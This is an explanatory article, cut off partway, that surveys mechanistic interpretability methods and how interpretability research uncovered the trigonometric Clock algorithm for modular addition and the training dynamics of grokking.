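# Learned algorithms found by mechanistic interpretability: modular arithmetic, search and planning in game-playing agents

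## What it means to find an algorithm inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but they don't write its computations. Those develop during training, which adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs are mostly right. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the research to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In a handful of cases, researchers have found something recognisable: a trigonometric way of adding, a method for tracing paths through a tree, plans in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and future moves in a network that plays chess.

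All of these cases raise the question of whether a trained network works out its answers or relies on a large store of rules of thumb.

Modular addition illustrates the difference between memorizing answers and learning a rule. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. A network could get all the training questions right with a lookup table, but it would then do no better than guessing on the remaining 8,900 or so, while a network that had learned the rule would get those right too. The networks first memorized the training answers and later learned the rule. They fitted the training questions early, but their accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly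 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training questions. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

In this setting, an algorithm is a general procedure that a network learns in training, stores in its weights, and uses to produce right answers on inputs it has not seen. A heuristic is a rule of limited scope that often gives a good answer without working the problem through. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork in chess, where one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could favour forks purely because of their shape on the board, without calculating what follows.

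If a network correctly answers addition questions it hasn't seen before, it isn't using a lookup table. Accuracy on new chess positions rules out much less, because a large enough set of heuristics could also handle them. Even for addition, accuracy doesn't show which procedure the network has learned, since there is more than one way to add. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal computations to find out how it gets its answers.

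### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output, so they differ from input to input. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one computation.

Most of these networks are transformers, the design used in today's language models. A transformer takes its input as a row of tokens. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. In the addition network they are the two numbers and an equals sign, and in the chess network, Leela Chess Zero, they are the 64 squares of the board. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, 128 of them in the addition network. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each position in the row. Every later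 layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer deletes it.

Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from some positions to others, and the input determines how much comes from where. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, passing its numbers through a set of simple units called neurons. The final stage, the unembedding, converts the residual stream into logits, which are scores for the possible answers. A higher logit means a higher probability. The addition network produces 113 logits, and Leela produces one for every possible move.

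The Sokoban agent has a different design, a convolutional recurrent network. It keeps a list of activations for every square of the board. At each step, it updates each square from itself and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere, and feeds the result into the next step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with three such layers, which run three times for every move.

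### Tools for looking inside

Reading the weights is the most direct approach. Nanda and colleagues took the embedding of their addition network and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, whereas arbitrary numbers would have spread over all of them. Because weights are the same for every input, such a finding doesn't depend on which examples the researchers tested. But reading weights is rarely this easy. A researcher who had not thought to apply a Fourier transform would have seen noise in the same embedding. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress on them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that single neurons and single attention heads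 often respond to several unrelated things, so they need not be the units in which a network computes.

Probing starts with a guess about what the network represents. Researchers then train a small model, called a probe, to read that quantity from the network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on the chess network Leela to predict, before Leela had made any move, the square where its piece would land two moves later. The probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles that Leela solves.

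That figure means little without a control, because a probe can learn to extract information even from a network with random weights, which still turns its input into numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys studies in which probes decoded significant information from random features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a simple probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at better than chance, even when all the weights of BERT, the language model being probed, were randomised. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, and it reached 15%. Their finding is the gap between this and the 92% for the trained network. Hewitt and Liang proposed another control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They also train the probe on a second task with random labels, which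 it can only memorise, and trust it when it does well on the real task and badly on the random one.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the network, which may not use it. A failed probe is also weak evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that such a failure shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the place tested. By that standard, Taufeeque and colleagues slightly overstated one result. They used a probe to detect whether the Sokoban agent was walking in circles. It scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes", and they concluded that the network does not represent this information.

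Researchers can test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average, or its value on some other input, and measuring how much worse the network's answer gets. When Nanda and colleagues removed the few frequencies that their addition network relied on, its accuracy fell to chance; when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, its performance improved slightly. Results are seldom that clear, and ablation is imprecise because a part can matter for many reasons at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Removing a part may spoil the answer because the part stored the Colosseum's location, or merely because it detected that the sentence was in English.

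Ablation can also understate a part's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer partly compensated by contributing more. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, so removing a layer could weaken the answer by as little as 30% of that layer's original contribution.

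When a signal is deleted from a network, later units can appear to compensate for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation than self-repair. They varied the signal's strength on a scale λ from +1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). A later unit's contribution changed linearly, as own + γλ, where "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the signal and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was reliably negative for 52 of the 81 units tested. Those units counteract the signal even in the undamaged network, and deleting the signal removes that effect. The tests covered true-or-false judgements in four language models and a naming task in a fifth, so other cases of apparent repair may work differently. Under either explanation, a small loss after ablation does not prove that the removed part was unimportant.

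Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted. It copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the output of one layer with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carried information about which landmark it was. What the two sentences share, such as their language and grammar, does not affect the comparison. Jenner and colleagues did the equivalent in chess with two positions that differ slightly, such as by one added or missing piece.

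Copying values in only one direction can miss part of a circuit, because each direction tests something different. Copying a value from a failing run into a working run tests whether the original value was necessary, while copying a value from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one fixes the output, but corrupting only one has no visible effect.

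A patching result holds only for the inputs tested. It can also change with the method, as Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) when they varied how to corrupt the input and how to score the output. Finally, a patch can succeed by acting through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, constructs an example of this.

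The last tool, the logit lens, applies a network's output stage to an intermediate layer to show what the network would answer at that depth. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. The lens typically gave nonsense in the earliest layers of the language model GPT-2, then words of roughly the right kind, then better and better guesses. For instance, an early guess for the word after "model with 175" was "million", while the actual word was "billion". Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the method to Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and read off a preferred chess move at every layer.

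The lens shows the answer the network would give with its later layers switched off, which is not quite the same as an intermediate answer of the whole network. It can also miss information that a middle layer contains, because that layer may encode it differently from the last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues report that on one passage the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas a version they trained to translate between layers gave interpretable output earlier.

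### Four grades of evidence

These tools support claims of different strength, and it helps to keep four grades apart. With the addition network as the example, they are:

1. Information is present. A probe can read the sum from the activations, and cannot do so in a suitable control.
2. The information is causally used. Changing the internal value for the sum changes the answer in the expected way.
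3. Someone understands the weights that compute it, and can show how they turn the two inputs into the sum.
4. The explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs, including the inputs on which the network goes wrong.

Much of the argument over individual cases arises because researchers use evidence of one grade to support a claim of another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in terms of causal inference. They explain that a correlation between an activation and a behaviour does not establish what changing the activation would do, and that an intervention that works on a set of test inputs does not establish that it has acted on the one mechanism responsible.

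The second grade needs controls as much as the first. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) looked for the internal trace of a misleading hint in language models that had to explain their own answers. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations encoded the hint almost perfectly, and editing the activations along it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect was not evidence that the model used the hint.

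A network can causally use a value without that value determining the output, because other parts of the network may push the output more strongly in the other direction. Sandmann and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that researchers have found in the chess network, and shown to be active, also determines the move.

At the third grade, an explanation can fit the evidence well while other explanations fit it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects studies in which several incompatible circuits accounted equally well for the same behaviour, and some in which causal methods produced explanations of random networks. The natural check is whether an explanation helps predict what the network will do. Sharkey and colleagues even define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal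 with it. Yet according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers usually predict the effects of their own interventions and rarely the network's outputs on new inputs. The same paper shows that researchers can reach the grades out of order. In its artificial tasks, they could predict from simple attention patterns which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even when those patterns had no straightforward role in carrying out the rule.

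### Plan, look-ahead and search

The game-playing cases require three more terms. A plan is a represented sequence of future actions that influences what the agent does now. A representation that a probe can use to predict an agent's next five steps is a plan only if changing it changes those steps. Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one, as when a chess player gives up a knight because checkmate follows. Search also requires generating several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best.

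Researchers disagree about what should count as search, partly because of its link to the idea of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. The distinction between having a plan and comparing several is still usable, and the two main game studies observe it. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play and state that they did not test whether it compares several lines. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the evidence that their Sokoban agent has a plan conclusive and the evidence that it searches suggestive, since a network might also reach a decent plan by heuristics, without comparing it with others.

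## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking on modular addition with 97 numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* recounts. They noticed that their network had arranged the numbers in a circle but did not explain how it used the circle. Nanda and colleagues explained how a simpler network adds with 113 numbers. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and gets the answer from the result. Most of these steps are visible in the network's weights.

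### The task and the network

The network receives a, b and an equals sign, and has to output (a + b) mod 113. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer for 40,000 passes through 30% of the input pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. The numbers enter as bare labels, so the input contains no information about their order, such as 51 coming after 50.

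At the equals sign, where the network produces its answer, each head puts only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention on the equals sign itself, so it in effect divides its attention between a and b. The residual stream also carries the attention layer's output past the MLP directly to the logits, but removing this path doesn't change accuracy. The 113 logits are therefore well approximated by multiplying the activations of the 512 MLP neurons by a single matrix of fixed weights.

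### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication; most researchers now call it the Clock algorithm. It starts from a whole number k between 1 and 56, the frequency, which sets a rotation speed w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

1. Place each input on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb), sin(wb). Adding 113 to a number adds exactly k full turns and leaves it where it was, so the circle takes care of the remainder.

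2. Combine the two angles with the angle-sum identities:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Score every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the combined one:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. Repeat this for a few frequencies and add up the scores, each with its own weight. The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

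A neural network can do most of this easily. The embedding has a separate row of weights for each number, so it can store any cosines and sines as a lookup table. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so they can also be weights. Step 2 is hard because it multiplies a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, which weighted sums alone cannot do.

For a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, so the right answer modulo 113 is 17. At k = 14, the number 50 is 14 × 50 = 700 steps around the circle, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. Removing whole turns leaves 22 steps. Likewise, 80 is at step 103. Adding the two gives 125 steps, or 12 after removing another whole turn. The candidate 17 is also at step 12, so it scores cos(0) = 1. The candidate 18 is at step 26, 14 steps too far, and scores 0.712.

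The network holds cosines and sines rather than angles, so it has to get the same result through the identity for the cosine of a sum. For 50, the cosine is 0.341 and the sine is 0.940. For 80, they are 0.849 and −0.528. The identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, four of the candidates score as follows:

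| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

People don't add like this. Nanda told Quanta Magazine that for something built out of linear algebra it makes a lot of sense.

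### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle a single frequency would be enough, since only the right answer scores exactly 1, but the margin would be very small. Because 113 is prime, the 113 candidates occupy 113 evenly spaced points on the circle at every frequency, so the right answer always has a wrong candidate on each side that scores 0.998. At k = 14 these are the candidates 8 away from the answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. The right answer scores only 0.0015 higher. To turn that into a gap of 10 between logits, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes weights that large.

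A second frequency, k = 35, separates the answer from candidates 8 away, which are almost on the opposite side of the circle and score −0.990. Candidates 16 away still score well at both frequencies, with 0.994 and 0.962, but k = 52 gives them −0.651. (Nanda and colleagues, who use the same example, give −0.56, apparently a slip.) Summed over all five frequencies, these candidates, 1 and 33 in the example, are still the strongest wrong answers, with 2.59 against 5 for the correct answer. The scores depend only on the distance between c and the true sum, so the correct answer's lead of 2.41 is the same for every question.

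In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that if a network's frequencies are picked at random, the number needed to put the right answer well ahead of every wrong one grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their inequality implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead of more than 0.4. They note that networks can also learn solutions with a single frequency, but rarely do.

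### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues support their account with four lines of evidence, which run from suggestive patterns to direct interventions.

In the Fourier spectrum of the embedding, six frequencies have appreciable strength. The later parts of the network make significant use of five of them, called the key frequencies. One attention head's attention to a rises and falls at one key frequency, 35, as the inputs change, and the first MLP neuron's activation does so at another, 42. The logits, treated as a function of both inputs, could contain 12,769 different wave components, but only 20 are sizeable, and these are products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies. This evidence shows that the network uses waves, but not how it computes with them.

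The output weights implement step 3 of the algorithm. The matrix that turns 512 neurons into 113 logits could combine the neurons in up to 113 independent ways, but in effect it uses ten, a cosine and a sine of c for each key frequency. An approximation built from these ten leaves a residual whose norm is under 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

The algorithm also predicts what the neurons must supply to those ten directions, namely cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at k = 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

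44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

as the two largest terms. The identity requires two equal coefficients with opposite signs, and these are nearly that. Across the ten directions, the single predicted term explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance, meaning the variation from one input pair to another. The final formula, a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the key frequencies, explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits, with only five fitted numbers.

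Individual neurons are also consistent with this algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for k = 14 influence the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency. The network therefore runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel, each at a different frequency, and adds the results at the end.

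A good fit could still miss something the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A loss of zero is perfect, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their quadratic expressions | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
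| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights use | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does no harm.

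Reducing the loss by 70% or 80% has no practical effect, because a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that the network already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. The reductions do show that the discarded parts were noise. The stronger result is in the last row, where the network without its ten directions does worse than uniform guessing.

Of the four grades of evidence, this covers causal use and much of the third, which is reading the weights. The fourth is hard to test fully here because the network is almost perfectly accurate and so makes almost no mistakes for the explanation to predict.

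### Other runs, and multiplication

Nanda and colleagues found the same result when they trained the network from four other random starts. Each run produced its own set of three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies instead lowered it, as it had in the first run.

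They then varied the size of the training set, the number of layers and the modulus, and concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some variation of the algorithm. All of these networks use trigonometric functions in some way, but the five-cosine formula describes some much more closely than others. With a modulus of 109, the formula explained 95% or more of the variance in the logits of all five networks. With two layers it explained 84% to 92%, and in one network trained on 80% of the pairs it explained only 64%. Three networks trained with light dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, had eight or nine key frequencies and no sparse pattern in their embeddings, and the formula explained 71% to 74%.

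*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) tests the idea more demandingly by applying it to multiplication. Nguyen trained the same kind of network, with the same settings, to multiply numbers from 1 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on such problems used all frequencies, with no visible structure. Nguyen first relabelled each number by its exponent when written as a power of 3 in this arithmetic. Multiplying powers adds their exponents (3^α × 3^β = 3^(α+β)), so a network that works with the exponents only has to add.

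In the ordinary order, the embedding had no key frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons met Nguyen's threshold for a single frequency. Relabelled by exponent, the same embedding had four key frequencies, and 496 neurons (96.9%) met the threshold. Nobody had applied this ordering to such a network before. About 80% of Nguyen's training runs on this problem gave the same result. Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of spectra and fits, without ablations.

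### Where the multiplication happens

The 2023 analysis was least complete on step 2, the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons output the right products, but they explained only part of how the network computes them.

Some come from attention. An attention head reads from a with some weight p and from b with weight 1 − p, and p itself depends on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that p is close to ½ + s(a) − s(b), where s is a wave of one frequency; this fits each head with at least 97.9% of the variance explained. If v(a) and v(b) are what the head copies from the two positions, its output is

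p·v(a) + (1 − p)·v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (s(a) − s(b))(v(a) − v(b))

Multiplying out the last term gives s(a)v(b) and s(b)v(a), each a wave in one input times a wave in the other. Two of the four heads make these products, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads copy the same information with opposite patterns, so their products cancel, leaving a stronger copy of the inputs' own waves. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it.

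Attention doesn't compute products for the other three key frequencies, so the MLP has to compute at least those products. But a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it doesn't multiply numbers together. The quadratic expressions describe what the neurons output but don't explain how a layer of ReLUs produces it.

### The MLP as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for a simpler kind of network. They studied transformers with a modulus of 59 in which attention is constant, always half to a and half to b. (Such networks use a procedure known as the Pizza algorithm.) Attention then can't multiply anything, and the MLP receives only the average of the two embeddings:

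½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

The MLP's input already encodes the sum a + b, but at half the required frequency and multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b, so the MLP has to double the angle.

Yip and colleagues looked at the phase of each neuron, meaning how far its wave is shifted around the circle. Leaving the factor in front aside, a neuron with phase φ computes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] and contributes to the logit of c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases of the different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons in a frequency group therefore approximates an integral over all phases, and that integral has an exact value:

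∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score from step 3. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width.

The identity works because a ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave, leaving a mixture of a constant, the original wave at half strength, a wave at twice the frequency, and some weaker waves at higher frequencies. The output weights, with their doubled phases, match the wave at twice the frequency. Everything else cancels when the contributions from all around the circle are added. No single neuron performs the multiplication or represents the answer. In *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, an earlier version of the work, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) conclude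 that several neurons together can produce a continuous quantity, so neurons are not merely on-off switches that test for features.

Yip and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing the sum over neurons with the exact integral for every input. In their main network, which had four key frequencies, the error was 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size.

Yip and colleagues also wanted to bound the error without running the MLP on every input. The function being integrated has a slope of at most 2, so each rectangle's error is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase, integrated over the rectangle's width. Summing these limits, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives a bound from the weights alone that holds for all inputs. The resulting bounds were 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer,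 because there would be no such shortcut without an explanation. However, the bounds are at least about ten times the measured error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles offset each other.

The account fits most but not all of their networks. They trained 151, and in 100 of these each neuron's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides. Of those 100, 78 clearly showed the doubled phases at every key frequency, and 54 passed a test for evenly spaced phases. The integration itself held up better, with all measured errors below 0.1 in 295 of the 358 combinations of network and key frequency across the 100 networks.

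The factor that depends on a − b is close to zero when the two inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle, so the score should nearly vanish there, but the logits hardly showed this weakness. The plain formula cos(w(a+b−c)) matched the logits with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.86 for the formula with the factor. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This second wave adds most to the right answer when the main wave's contribution is close to zero.

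### Does the account carry over?

Yip and colleagues did not analyse the mod-113 network, so their explanation fills the gap in the account of that network only if MLPs in other networks work the same way. There is good but indirect evidence that they do.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found doubled and evenly spread phases in a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. They describe the result as a majority vote. In a simplified version where neurons square their input, each neuron's contribution to the logit of c contains the signal cos(w(a+b−c)) and two error terms. Only the error terms depend on the neuron's phase, so over many neurons with different phases, the errors cancel and the signal adds up.

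He and colleagues also tested which property of the ReLU matters by replacing the ReLUs in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value |x| or with x². With x or x³ it dropped to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. A ReLU is half x plus half |x|, and by this test the network needs only the |x| half. That fits the integral, in which the x half contributes nothing.

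*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the phases don't need careful arrangement. Even if each neuron has independent random phases for a and b, and an output phase equal to their sum, the probability that a ReLU network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

The closest evidence on networks with learnable attention, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, comes from *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). In one such network, with a modulus of 59, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency group were almost entirely a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, as in networks with constant attention. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see this as a conflict with the quadratic description from 2023. The two descriptions are more compatible than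 they seem, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, and a ReLU adds quadratic terms to any wave. But if the mod-113 network works the same way, its attention heads supply few of the products, and the MLP makes most of them by integration.

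## How the addition algorithm forms during training

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in the tables of various operations. In their main example, division modulo 97, they trained the network on half the table. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly changed for 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million.

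The delay grew as the amount of training data shrank. When a network learned to combine permutations from 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and unseen questions rose almost together. Networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as those trained with most other changes to the training method.

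### Measuring the circuit before it shows

Accuracy alone can't show whether a network learns the algorithm at the jump or gradually beforehand. Training loss can't either, because memorisation and the Clock algorithm both give correct answers to the training questions. Nanda and colleagues distinguished memorisation from the algorithm using progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. They used the finished network's five key frequencies to analyse earlier stages of the same training run.

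The first measure, restricted loss, is computed from only the parts of the logits that the Clock algorithm would produce, which are a constant and the waves that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. If the loss is low without the rest of the logits, the algorithm is enough to produce the correct answers.

The second, excluded loss, instead removes the key frequencies from the logits, keeps the rest and measures the loss on the training questions. Nothing ties a lookup table's output to the five key frequencies, so it is spread over all frequencies and most of it survives the removal, while most of the Clock algorithm's output is lost. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network answers from memory, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for the same questions.

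The two measures divide the run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

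During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the addition algorithm on the training questions, while the ordinary losses barely change. The sum of its squared weights falls over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the switch. Test accuracy jumps later, during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised solution and the sum of squared weights drops sharply.

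On this evidence, the jump comes at the end of a long period in which the network builds the algorithm. However, the measures require the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can compute them only after training, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would come.

### Why weight decay favours the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that weight decay leads training to favour efficient circuits, which produce large logits from small weights. A network that already gets every training question right can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. When two circuits both produce the correct training answers, training therefore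 gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

Grokking then needs three conditions: the network has a circuit that generalises, that circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, and it is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions were enough with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood for the circuits and training adjusted only their strengths. With all three conditions, the loss on unseen questions fell after a delay. The loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient than the memorising one, and the delay disappeared when both tables were learned equally quickly.

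The theory also predicts a critical dataset size below which memorising takes less weight than the Clock algorithm, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra training example and the Clock algorithm does not. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete addition table for modulus 113 and then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks' accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts.

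Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, so middling accuracy on unseen questions is possible under the theory but not guaranteed. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples (12% to 16% of the table), at least six ended with middling accuracy, including one at 83%.

The explanation depends on weight decay, so it does not cover the million-step run that Power and colleagues used to illustrate grokking, which had none. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly.

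In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested the role of weight decay by changing the learning rule. A learning rule combines a method for working out how each neuron should change with an optimiser that turns this signal into weight updates. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31. The networks fitted the training questions under every rule, but under four rules their accuracy on unseen questions stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. One of the four was feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights and so doesn't follow the true gradient.

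Some combinations of weights can change without affecting the network's answer to any training example. Training on the data does not maintain these combinations, so weight decay should remove them unless a learning signal that is not a true gradient keeps restoring them. Sager and colleagues measured the norm of the weights that remained in these combinations. It averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 under learning rules that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 under those that led only to memorisation. Among runs that used the same rule, however, the norm did not predict which would grok.

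### How much exists at memorisation

Nanda and colleagues found that their network was not yet using the key frequencies at the end of memorisation. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, argues that most of the algorithm has already formed by then. Swaroop's networks are simpler, with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention, and they learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the addition table. In the trained networks, each useful neuron has a single dominant frequency, and the phase of its output weights equals the sum of its two input phases.

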